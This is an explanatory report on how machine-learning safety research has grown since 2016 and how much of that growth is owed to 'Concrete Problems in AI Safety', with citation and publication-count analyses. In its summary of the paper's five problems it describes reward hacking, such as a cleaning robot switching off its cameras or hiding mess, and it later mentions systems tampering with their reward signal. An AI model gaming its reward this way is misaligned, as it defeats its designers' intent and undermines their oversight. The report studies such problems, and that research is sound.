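# The growth of machine-learning safety research since 2016, and how much of it is owed to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

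## The 2016 paper and the ways of measuring a research field

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or from trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. On 21 June 2016, six machine-learning researchers posted "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to the preprint server arXiv. They listed five ways a learning system might cause an accident and suggested experiments on each. Safety research has grown many times over since then, and the paper gets some of the credit. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe it as an influential work that set the field's early technical agenda.

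Three of the authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory about six months old. Paul Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford.

### The framing and the five problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real-world AI system. It acknowledges worries about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than humans, but argues that accidents can be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios, which tend to lead to speculative and imprecise discussion. The paper does not dismiss the long-term worries, and suggests that empirical study of practical problems in current systems would probably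 help against both short-term and long-term risks.

Amodei explained where this came from in an interview published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He had looked for earlier work and found two bodies of it. Machine-learning researchers had written about particular failures, but in largely unconnected parts of the literature and often for a single application. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came from outside machine learning, had written about AIs smarter than humans. Amodei found their writing thought-provoking but wanted to stay with the kinds of system that people were already building, because researchers can test an idea on them, see which part of it fails and try again.

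"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the five problems with a cleaning robot. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and receives a numerical reward. It computes the reward from an objective function, the formula its designers wrote to express what they want.

Two of the problems arise because the formula is wrong. *Negative side effects* occur when the formula leaves something out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room may knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't lower its reward. *Reward hacking* occurs when the robot can score well without doing the job. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its cameras, or cover the mess with something it cannot see through.

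*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training a system when its objective is correct but takes too much effort to evaluate often. A cleaning robot's owner could say whether each object on the floor is rubbish but wouldn't want to be asked every two minutes, so the robot has to learn from a few answers.

The last two problems come from the learning process itself. *Safe exploration* means trying new things without causing a disaster. The robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but it should never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. *Robustness to distributional shift* means behaving sensibly in conditions unlike those of training. A robot trained to clean factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash an office pet.

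The list was usable because it came with proposed experiments, most of them within reach of a graduate student. For side effects, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a toy environment in which an agent must move a block among randomly placed vases, with no instruction to avoid breaking them. For oversight, it proposed standard control tasks in which the agent sees its reward on only a random 10% of attempts, to test whether it can still learn nearly as fast. For distributional shift, it proposed building a speech recogniser that is trained on a standard dataset and gives well-calibrated confidence on noisy and accented speech.

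"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" openly acknowledges that much of this was old. It calls the literature on safe exploration sizable, and arguably the largest for any of the five problems, and refers readers to two existing reviews. For distributional shift, it names so many relevant fields, from anomaly detection to econometrics, that a full survey would have needed a separate paper. There was much less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking. Work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical, apart from some studies of feedback loops in online advertising, and for side effects the paper suggests starting with what it calls very simple experiments. This unevenness makes it hard to assign credit for later research. A 2019 paper on safe exploration may build on a literature that already had its own reviews in 2015, while a 2019 paper on side effects had little other work to build on.

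### The first reception

OpenAI and Google announced the paper within a day or so. In OpenAI's post, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman noted that many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. They acknowledged that many of the problems were not new and hoped the paper would draw more people into the work. In Google's post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and presented the five problems as issues that were minor at the time but would matter for future systems.

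Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had by then decided to make risks from advanced AI a major priority for the year. On 22 June its head, Karnofsky (2016), wrote in a short post, also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that his organisation was "very excited" about the paper. He recommended it to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable it was to reduce these risks, and as a guide to the research he would most like to fund. He also disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) already lists Amodei and Steinhardt as its scientific advisors.

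The warmest early praise came from people close to the work. The paper's acknowledgements name Brockman, Karnofsky, and Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute. Krakovna had given detailed feedback on the draft, and her institute had funded Christiano. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called the paper a milestone but placed it within a trend already under way, noting that it followed soon after a Google DeepMind and Oxford Future of Humanity Institute paper on safely interrupting learning agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked for years on the more philosophical side of the subject, called the agenda very promising in its newsletter.

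Oren Etzioni's view is better evidence because he had no stake in the paper. He ran the Allen Institute for AI and had complained that talk of AI's dangers was too vague for scientists to engage with. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" met that objection. He told MIT Technology Review that these were "the right people asking the right questions", and added that time would tell about the answers.

Karnofsky's essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published shortly before the paper, gives some evidence of what machine-learning researchers thought at the time. He reported that his staff had requested 35 conversations with researchers they did not know well, particularly sceptics, and had held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, although a few prominent people who might have been hostile declined to talk. Most of the researchers had not spent much time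 on the question. Karnofsky also found little overlap between the staff of organisations working on AI risk and people with mainstream machine-learning experience, and he wrote that much of his near-term goal was to increase the number of technically trained people in the field. Two days after his post on the paper, he added a pointer to it in the essay's passage on technical challenges. A funder was therefore already trying to expand the field before the paper existed, and then used the paper for that purpose.

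In August 2016, two months after publication, Amodei's impression was that the field had begun to grow. He told Conn's listeners that too few people had worked on such questions a year earlier, that more were now arriving, and that several had told him since he moved to OpenAI that they wanted to work on the paper's topics. This is one author's recollection, and it doesn't show whether the paper recruited these people or they were coming anyway.

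### What there is to count

Nobody keeps a register of safety research, so every estimate of its growth relies on indirect evidence. Citations are the easiest to find, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has thousands. Each one shows that a later author knew of the paper, or at least copied the reference, but not that the later work would have been different without it. An author may cite a famous paper in the first paragraph as a courtesy and never return to it.

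Counting safety papers, whether or not they cite a particular work, comes closer to measuring output, but the count depends on which sources it includes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) draws on 102,329 conference papers and deliberately excludes preprints. Such a collection misses "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" itself, which was released as a preprint, and any other work that researchers put online but never sent to a conference. Counting papers also gives a ten-page proof and a minor benchmark the same weight.

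Workshops, the small meetings held alongside a big conference, tend to show a new interest early, since a few organisers can start one before there are enough finished papers to fill a session. But the conference decides how many workshops to host, and organisers choose titles they think will attract people. University groups show whether professors are training students in the subject, which changes more slowly and lasts longer. Lists of these groups can mislead, though, because a professor may be included for a single project, and a list started in 2022 will cover groups that closed in 2019 poorly.

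Headcount comes closest to measuring effort, but it is also the least certain of these measures. Companies seldom publish how many of their staff work on safety, and many people divide their time, so anyone counting them has to guess. None of the measures shows whether the research was good.

### Counts, shares and rates

The *count* is the number of safety papers in a period. The *share* is the count divided by the total number of papers in the same conferences or database. The *growth factor* is the later figure divided by the earlier one. The *yearly growth rate* is the steady annual increase that would produce that factor, or F^(1/T) − 1 for a growth factor F over T years.

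In a hypothetical example, a group of conferences accepts 5,000 papers in one year, 100 of them on safety, and 25,000 papers five years later, 500 of them on safety. The number of safety papers has risen fivefold, or about 38% a year (5^(1/5) − 1), but their share has stayed at 2%. Safety has grown at the same rate as the conferences overall, so these figures show no extra growth that would need a special cause. The 400 extra papers still add to safety research, so the count is the right measure of how much is being found out, while the share is needed to tell whether machine-learning researchers have turned towards safety.

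The invented conferences resemble real ones. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a tenfold rise, or about 26% a year. (One of the five, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014, so the true growth is somewhat lower.) ICLR, one of the three main machine-learning conferences with NeurIPS and ICML, grew faster. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), it accepted 198 papers in 2017 and roughly nineteen times as many in 2025, a rise of about 44% a year. A subject that kept the same share of ICLR papers would also have grown roughly nineteenfold.

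*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) follows 13 top conferences from 2000 to 2024 and finds that publication sped up after 2015 in all five subfields it compares, probably because of deep learning and the spread of large public datasets. Citations also grew much faster after 2015. Publication and citation counts for almost any area of AI will therefore show faster growth from about the time the 2016 paper appeared.

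### Two definitions, two histories

Counting AI safety papers requires a definition of AI safety, and there is no agreed one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a *broad definition*, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, as well as general robustness and explainability. They concede that people in the field often talk as if only catastrophic risks from future systems counted.

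A *narrow definition* follows that second habit. In *Whose Safety?*, a study written with Serena Oduro, Silva (2026) reserves "safety" for work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Misalignment here means that a system pursues something its designers did not intend. The study puts robustness and explanation for narrow or already deployed models in a second class, and discrimination and privacy in a third. Silva calls these definitions the study's main design decision, because the language model that sorts the papers applies them as given. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead limits safety to unintended harm, which leaves deliberate attacks to security.

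Neither the broad nor the narrow definition fits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse and transparency as related problems, separate from the five it focuses on.

| Example of research | One of the five problems in 2016? | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking in a highly capable model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe exploration by a small robot | Yes | Yes | No |
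| An image classifier's robustness to unfamiliar pictures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misuse of a highly capable model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interpreting a highly capable model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness and privacy | No | Yes | No |

A broad count gives a lower growth factor because it includes robustness, which was a busy subject well before 2016. A narrow count starts close to zero, so even a modest absolute rise gives a very large growth factor. On Silva's definition, safety made up 0.5% of the 6,946 papers that eight conferences accepted in 2020 (two more in the study did not meet that year), or about 35 papers. The narrow count also leaves out much of the work that followed the 2016 agenda most closely, because in the first years after the paper there were few highly capable systems to study and researchers used small robots, toy worlds and image classifiers. It can therefore make the field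 look as if it began around 2020, when a reader of the 2016 paper would have said it was already well under way.

The remaining questions are how much safety research grew after 2016, by each of these measures and under each definition, and how much of that growth would not have happened without the 2016 framing.

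## Citations of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In August 2025, Google Scholar listed 3,661 works that cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In March 2026, a site that aggregates citation data showed 2,149, about 40% fewer, although papers rarely lose citations. Both numbers are second-hand, and the underlying counts change from week to week, so they support only a rough estimate of a few thousand citations.

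A few thousand citations is still a lot for safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a data page from a project at Georgetown University, gives an average of 48.1 citations for safety articles published between 2019 and 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. The average for China is 35.5. The comparison favours the 2016 paper somewhat, because it has had longer to collect citations than any of those articles. Age probably also explains some of the gap between the two countries. China's yearly output of safety articles grew by 365% over the period and America's by 66%, so a typical Chinese article is newer.

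### Why the indexes disagree

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is awkward to index because it never became a journal article or a conference paper. It is a 29-page preprint, revised once, in July 2016. The computer-science bibliography dblp files it under "CoRR", the name of arXiv's computer-science section. Authors may therefore cite it as either an arXiv preprint or a CoRR paper, and an index has to count both as citations of the same document.

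Google Scholar gives high totals because it searches the open web and counts citations from theses, preprints and reports as well as from journals. It also tries to merge different versions of a work. Other indexes cover fewer publications or filter them more strictly.

Rankless, a site that profiles scholars using the open database OpenAlex, is an extreme case. Rankless' *Dario Amodei* lists 14 papers by the 2016 paper's first author, most of them on neuroscience or protein analysis, but not "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The way the site filters works may be the reason. Rankless' *Data release* (2026) starts with 284 million articles, conference papers, books, chapters and reviews, and keeps the 99 million that at least one indexed work has cited and that pass a check on authorship. It does not name preprints among the types it includes. The site also warns of incomplete records and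 of errors in telling authors apart.

The same page lists 17,900 total citations for Amodei and 1,100 "indexed" ones, meaning citations from papers that someone else has cited in turn. In April 2026, Scinapse's *Dario Amodei* page listed 48 publications and 11,300 citations. The eight works on which he was lead author had 3,109 citations combined, fewer than Google Scholar had listed for the 2016 paper alone eight months earlier.

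These choices also affect how citation counts appear to change from year to year. A citing paper published last month has usually had no time to attract citations of its own, so Rankless's rule leaves it out. This makes almost any paper's citations seem to fall in the most recent years.

Dates are also a problem, as Riedel and Deibel found when they compiled a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They dated each preprint by its first appearance, but changed the date to the year of publication once a journal or conference accepted it. As a result, they dated one paper to 2020 even though it had been online since at least 2017. They took citation counts from Google Scholar using software that returned totals without dates and, in a couple of cases, matched the wrong paper. They did not plot citations by year, partly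 because newer papers have had less time to accumulate them.

To count the 2016 paper's citations reliably by year, a researcher would have to download the list of citing works, remove duplicates, date each work by its first appearance, and leave out the current, unfinished year.

### Allowing for the growth of machine learning

Even perfect yearly citation counts would need adjusting, because each year there are far more papers that could cite any given work. The simplest adjustment is to divide the citations a paper receives in a year by the number of machine-learning papers published that year.

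The five leading AI conferences described earlier grew by an average of 26% a year. At that rate, they would have had about 2,400 papers in 2017, compared with about 12,000 in 2024. Suppose the 2016 paper received 100 citations in 2017 and 500 in 2024. Its citations would have risen fivefold, but its standing among researchers would not have changed, because it would have had 4.2 citations per hundred conference papers in both years. This ratio is an index, not a percentage of papers, since many of the citing works appear outside those conferences.

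The same reasoning applies to the real total of 3,661 citations. If the citation rate grew exactly as fast as machine learning did, the field's growth rate determines how many citations should have come in the first twelve months after June 2016 and how many in the twelve months before August 2025.

| Assumed growth of the field | Citations in the first twelve months | Citations in the last twelve months |
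|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 |
| 26% a year, as at the five conferences | 130 | 860 |
| 44% a year, as at ICLR | 60 | 1,170 |

These are benchmarks for reading yearly citation counts. If a paper's citations rose from 130 to 860 a year, they would only have kept pace with the growth of the five conferences, and they would have grown more slowly than ICLR. Rising citations are evidence that researchers turned towards the paper only if they outpace the benchmark, and the choice of benchmark makes a large difference.

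Dividing citations of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by the number of machine-learning papers is safer than dividing by the number of safety papers, which can hide the paper's effect on the amount of safety research. If the paper had doubled that amount, and the additional papers cited it as often as the rest did, its citations and the number of safety papers would both have doubled, leaving the ratio unchanged. Safety is a small part of machine learning, so even a large effect on safety research would barely change the total number of machine-learning papers.

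### What authors use the paper for

A citation index counts every citation equally, but authors cite earlier work for different reasons. They may use a method from it, such as an algorithm or a dataset, adopt its statement of a problem and try to solve it, or just mention it in passing out of courtesy.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes experiments but contains no finished algorithm for others to run. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote it, lists it among his "position papers on research agendas" in a profile for the Future of Life Institute. Most of its citations should therefore come from papers that adopt one of its problems or mention it in passing, and a few from papers that built an experiment it suggested. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments released in 2017, comes close to the last group.

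Citation counts are a poor way to compare the influence of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on safety research with that of other well-known works of the period. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, has far more citations, partly because it introduced a quick method for making such inputs, and anyone who tests a defence with that method has to cite it. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which Christiano and Amodei also co-wrote, gave researchers a training method that companies later adapted for chatbots, and many of its citations are due to the success of those products. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a book for a general audience, cited by philosophers, lawyers and economists as well as computer scientists, and its various editions and translations are hard to match in a citation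 index.

A paper's audience affects how often it is cited, even between two papers on nearly the same subject. Riedel and Deibel warn that papers on the borderline of their topic, such as those on self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate a ranking by citations. As an example, Steinhardt pointed out to them that their database included one 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on making image classifiers robust but left out another from the same year with four times as many citations.

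A map of safety research from the Future of Life Institute, by its own account, "borrows heavily" from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", two MIRI research agendas and the institute's own earlier priorities. Under scalable oversight, it lists supervised, semi-supervised and active reward learning, distant supervision and hierarchical reinforcement learning, all of which the 2016 paper had proposed as approaches to that problem. This is a very clear example of later work adopting the paper's problem statement, but a citation index gives it no more weight than any other of the map's more than 400 references.

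Some tools are designed to distinguish such cases. Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, labels many citations as background, method or result. Software from the company scite sorts citations into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. Neither scheme fits a position paper well. A passing mention and the adoption of a whole research problem would both usually count as background, and it is unclear how a later experiment could support or contradict a list of open problems.

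No published study seems to have sorted the citations of the 2016 paper by function. Two people could do it with a random sample of 200 citing works. They would independently read every passage that mentions the paper and record whether the work takes one of the five problems as its own subject, builds a proposed experiment, criticises the framing, or only mentions the paper in passing. They would have to read the passages rather than search for key phrases, since even the paper itself uses "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the text. If 30 of the 200 works had adopted a problem, the estimate would be 15%, give or take about five points. Out of 3,661 citations, that would mean somewhere between 370 and 730 works with a real debt to the paper. Finding out whether the proportion had changed over the years would take a larger sample, because with only 40 works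 from each two-year period the margin of error would be about eleven points.

Citations can also show which papers are related. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used three summaries of progress in safety, and the papers those summaries cite, to choose areas and search terms, then looked for clusters of related research. A similar analysis could show whether the works that cite the 2016 paper also cite one another, as one would expect if it had started a line of research, or are scattered across unrelated subjects.

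### From citations to influence

It is reasonable to treat citations as some evidence of influence, since researchers choose problems partly from what they read, but a citation doesn't show that the researcher would otherwise have worked on something else. Someone who had already decided to study robustness in 2021 needed a reference for the statement that robustness matters to safety, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was the obvious one. Each such newcomer adds a citation, whatever brought them into the field. Citations also lead to more citations, because researchers find references in other people's reference lists, and a paper that already appears in most of them is likely to appear in the next.

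The citation total also limits how much of the field can be credited directly to the paper. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. If all 3,661 citing works on Google Scholar were among them, they would make up about 6.5%. The true proportion must be lower, because some of the citing works date from before 2019 or after 2024 and others are theses or papers on different subjects. More than nine in ten articles in this very broad collection therefore do not cite the paper. A narrow definition of safety would include far fewer articles, and the proportion citing the paper could be a good deal higher.

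An article may draw on the paper without citing it. Once a term such as "reward hacking" becomes common, people use it without a source or cite a more recent paper that cites the original. Sociologists of science call this obliteration by incorporation. It affects the most successful ideas most, so citation counts can understate the influence of a paper whose main contribution was a set of names and distinctions.

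Riedel and Steinhardt argued over how to judge influence in the comments on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. Riedel was inclined to leave out Hendrycks's papers on the ground that someone would have written them even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. Riedel added that a high citation count could not settle the matter unless one knew whether the citations came from safety papers. Steinhardt, who admitted to some bias because he knew the researchers and had worked with one of them, agreed that similar papers would probably have appeared within three years, but he thought it unreasonable to ask for more than that.

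Steinhardt preferred to look at the work that came afterwards. His example was verification, which means proving mathematically that a neural network will behave correctly over a range of inputs. Two early papers, one by Wong and Kolter and the other by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, had shown promising ways to do this, and many other researchers were by then trying to extend them. When a later paper improves an earlier proof technique, the influence is visible in the work itself. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left fewer traces of this kind because it mostly gave readers problems to solve. If Steinhardt's estimate of three years also held for the 2016 paper, its contribution would have been to bring some of this research forward, which a citation total from 2025 does not measure.

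## Safety papers in scholarly databases

Many safety papers do not cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". To count them, researchers either search large scholarly databases for words that safety papers tend to contain or train a classifier to recognise such papers in the databases. Both methods show fast growth after 2016, but their counts differ greatly. For 2017, the narrowest search finds 10 papers, while the broadest classifier implies about 2,200.

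### Searching by keyword

*AI Safety: State of the Field Through Quantitative Lens* (2020), by Juric, Sandic and Brcic of the University of Zagreb, gives an early count of safety papers published between 1985 and 2019. The researchers searched Google Scholar and two commercial indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, Scopus and Web of Science. They wrote thirteen queries on topics ranging from explainability to AI policy, adjusted them on Scopus until about 90% of the sampled results were relevant, and then ran the same queries on the other two databases.

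The 90% figure means that few of the papers found were irrelevant, but it doesn't show how many relevant papers the queries missed. The wording of the queries suggests they missed many. To count under distributional shift, a paper had to contain "artificial intelligence", "distributional shift" and either "generalization" or "safety". Many machine-learning papers on distributional shift never mention artificial intelligence, and many call the problem dataset shift or domain adaptation. The team dropped verification because no query gave clean enough results. It had no query for side effects or scalable oversight, two of the five problems.

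The queries may also have picked up papers that merely cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". All but one of the queries covered every field of a record, which in Scopus includes the reference list, so having the title there would be enough to match the general query for "AI safety".

Juric and colleagues found a marked increase in research since 2015. Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, contributed most, and work on adversarial examples and AI ethics also grew strongly. Reward hacking was still a small topic in 2019, as was interruptibility, the design of systems that people can safely switch off. The team suggested that some of this work might be private, since organisations such as MIRI had decided not to publish most of their research.

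The journals and keywords in the collection give a better idea of what the team counted. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical safety papers, with 249, and *Applied Soft Computing* came fifth. Decision trees appear 1,017 times as a keyword, fuzzy systems 929 times and genetic algorithms 738 times. These techniques are much older than the deep-learning boom. A search for "interpretable" or "explainable" probably finds much applied work on models simple enough for a person to follow, which has little to do with accidents as "Concrete Problems" defined them.

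*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) used a much narrower search. It searched Scopus for titles, abstracts and keywords containing "AI safety" or "safe AI", and ended up with 608 publications from 1995 to 20 June 2025.

| Year | Publications |
|---|---|
| 2012 to 2016 | 2 or 3 a year |
| 2017 | 10 |
| 2018 | 19 |
| 2019 | 31 |
| 2020 | 38 |
| 2021 | 47 |
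| 2022 | 45 |
| 2023 | 86 |
| 2024 | 198 |

The number of safety papers rose almost twentyfold between 2017 and 2024, an average of about 53% a year, but the growth was uneven. It had nearly stopped by 2022, and then the number more than quadrupled in two years. An obvious cause of this surge is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, six years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared.

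This search selects publications by the phrase "AI safety" more than by subject, so it misses a paper on reward hacking whose abstract never uses the phrase but includes an essay on regulation that uses it once. The numbers are also small enough for one person to affect them noticeably. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville has 25 publications in the collection, as many as the whole University of Oxford. Azmi and colleagues describe the 608 publications as the most cited, so they may have dropped less-cited ones. If so, the missing papers would be mostly recent, and the true rise would be steeper.

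In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wanted to show that peer-reviewed safety research covers far more than existential risk. They relied more on reading than on search terms. Their search of Web of Science and Scopus, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers that combined an AI term, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found another 117 by snowball sampling, which meant following references and citations from eleven starting papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

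They then screened titles and abstracts, and read the full text of the remaining papers. They rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not give the need for safe AI as part of their motivation, or that applied only to one narrow domain. They kept 383 papers, about one in seven. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with what they call undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that tamper with their own reward signal.

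The number of publications in this collection has grown since 2016, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that the spread of deep learning partly explains the growth. Their rule about motivation may also contribute. If two papers proposed the same defence against noisy data, one in 2014 and one in 2020, and only the second mentioned safe AI in its introduction, the rule would include only the second. If "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made it more common to justify robustness research in terms of safety, the collection would grow even if the research had not changed.

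### The Georgetown classifier

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), avoids some of these problems by classifying articles automatically. Its corpus combines records of more than 280 million scholarly articles from five sources, including arXiv, so it covers preprints. According to its *Documentation*, ETO dates each article by the earliest year any source gives, so a preprint keeps its original date when a journal later publishes it.

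ETO defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems do what their makers intend in real-world use, with minimal harmful side effects. The definition is deliberately broad, covering robustness to noisy or hostile inputs, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, testing, monitoring, and research on AI systems that work well with people. It includes, for example, articles on credit-scoring models that discriminate by race and articles on image recognition in bad weather.

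More surprisingly, the definition excludes research agendas and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. Articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future research are less likely to qualify. By these rules, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably not count as safety research.

The breadth of the definition also affects which organizations appear to be doing safety research. In ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024, the engineering firm Robert Bosch has 93, more than the chip-maker Nvidia. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, which ends with Baidu at 76. Labs like OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their research on their own websites and are small compared with IBM or Microsoft, so they have little weight in a count of articles.

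To build the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them using the same written definition and agreed with the first reader 75% of the time.

ETO then needed many more labelled examples than its staff could read, so it wrote or selected 83 rough rules, most of them based on particular words, venues or dates, and used them to produce approximate labels. It trained a statistical model on these labels to classify any article in the corpus. On a validation set of hand-labelled articles, 73.1% of those the model labelled as safety research were correctly labelled (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall).

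These two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total. If both rates held throughout the corpus, about 22,000 of the 30,000 labelled articles would actually be about safety, and the model would have missed about 5,500 more, for a true total of roughly 27,500.

The reported scores probably do not hold for the whole corpus, however. Judging by those scores, about three in ten articles in the validation set concerned safety, partly because ETO had collected candidates from safety-related conferences and workshops. In the whole corpus, the model labels only about 2% of AI articles as safety research. When safety articles are that rare, false positives can outnumber them even at a low error rate, so precision could be well below 73%. But it could also be higher, since an ordinary paper on machine translation is easier to reject than a safety workshop paper that falls just outside the definition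 of safety research. To find out, ETO would have to check a random sample of the articles its model has labelled.

Another problem is that some of the rules use an article's publication year as a clue to whether it concerns safety. ETO does not explain which years count in an article's favour. If the rules favour recent years, the approximate labels have some growth built into them, and the model may have learned this pattern. In a count used to measure growth, two articles with the same words should get the same label, even if one is from 2014 and the other from 2022.

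### Growth compared with AI publishing as a whole

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and reports growth of 315% over the period. The 2022 figure was therefore 4.15 times the 2017 figure, an average increase of about 33% a year. If growth was steady, there were about 2,200 safety articles in 2017 and 9,100 in 2022. The number of publications in the Scopus study rose 4.5-fold over the same five years, which is surprisingly close, given that the two collections differ in size by a factor of about two hundred.

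AI research as a whole also grew. ETO's *The state of global AI research* estimates that researchers released about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, and that yearly output more than doubled, which means it grew by somewhat more than 15% a year. Safety research grew faster, so its share of AI research rose, but by a factor of at most 2.1.

The same figures limit how much growth needs a special explanation. If safety had only kept pace with AI research, its 2022 output would have been at least twice its 2017 output. It was 4.15 times as large, so at most 52% of the safety articles published in 2022 exceed what general growth would have produced. Any cause particular to safety, the 2016 framing included, has to share that excess with the others. (The calculation starts in 2017, so it leaves out any effect the paper had in its first months.)

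ETO describes safety as about 2% of AI research, though dividing 30,000 by 1.2 million gives 2.5%. Both figures are averages over six years, so the share could have doubled within that period even though the average is low. Growth of 33% a year is faster than that of the five leading conferences (26%) but slower than that of ICLR (44%).

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* repeats the analysis for 2018 to 2023. It reports about 45,000 articles and growth of 312%, again about 33% a year, with an especially large jump in 2023. Safety's share is still about 2%, and the broad definition explains much of that stability. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies papers at three machine-learning conferences and finds that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

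For the third edition, which covers 2019 to 2024, ETO breaks the figures down by country.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019 to 2024 | Growth over the period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 11% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 36% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 17% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 74% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 19% |

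An article with authors in two countries counts once for each country. India's growth rate looks very high because India started with so few articles, perhaps 65 in 2019 if the growth was steady.

According to ETO, China's total output of AI articles rose by 119% over the period, and America's by 35%. Safety's share of AI research therefore roughly doubled in China and rose by a bit less than a quarter in the United States. Safety is still a larger part of American AI research, at about 4.5% of articles compared with 1.5% in China. However, the corpus covers Chinese journals poorly, and the almanac only includes articles with an English title or abstract.

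The United States had the slowest growth of the ten countries in ETO's table, although "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came entirely from researchers working there. This is weak evidence against the paper's influence, because American researchers were the most likely to read it early, and any surge among them in 2017 or 2018 would have raised the 2019 figure from which ETO measures growth.

The figures from the three editions can't be reliably joined into one series. In the 2017 to 2022 edition, 40% of about 30,000 safety articles had American authors, or roughly 12,000. In the next edition, it was 30% of about 45,000, or 13,500. The third edition lists 11,829, even though it replaced 2018 with 2024, when many more articles were published. The true number of American articles cannot have fallen like this. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors'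 institutions, which is the most likely reason for the drop.

### Clusters of papers that cite one another

For their CSET cluster study of February 2022, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya used a map of the scientific literature based on citations, so a paper could qualify without using any particular phrase. They found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers concerned AI and at least 5% contained one of their keywords. After reading lists of titles, they kept 13. They then checked random samples of papers and discarded any cluster in which less than 40% seemed relevant.

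Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. Three were largely about robustness (6,154 papers), two were about interpretability (5,004), and three covered reward learning (4,039), in which a system works out its goal from human behaviour or feedback instead of being given a formula for it. CSET found more than 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters, so safety papers made up about 0.8% of the total, less than half of ETO's estimate.

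The eight clusters include irrelevant papers and omit relevant ones found elsewhere. Toner and Acharya estimated the proportion of relevant papers in each cluster, and their estimates imply a total of about 12,500 safety papers. Some of these estimates were uncertain. For one reward-learning cluster, they gave the proportion as 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix. They also doubted whether reward learning belonged under safety, because much of the research was meant to make robots more responsive to their users.

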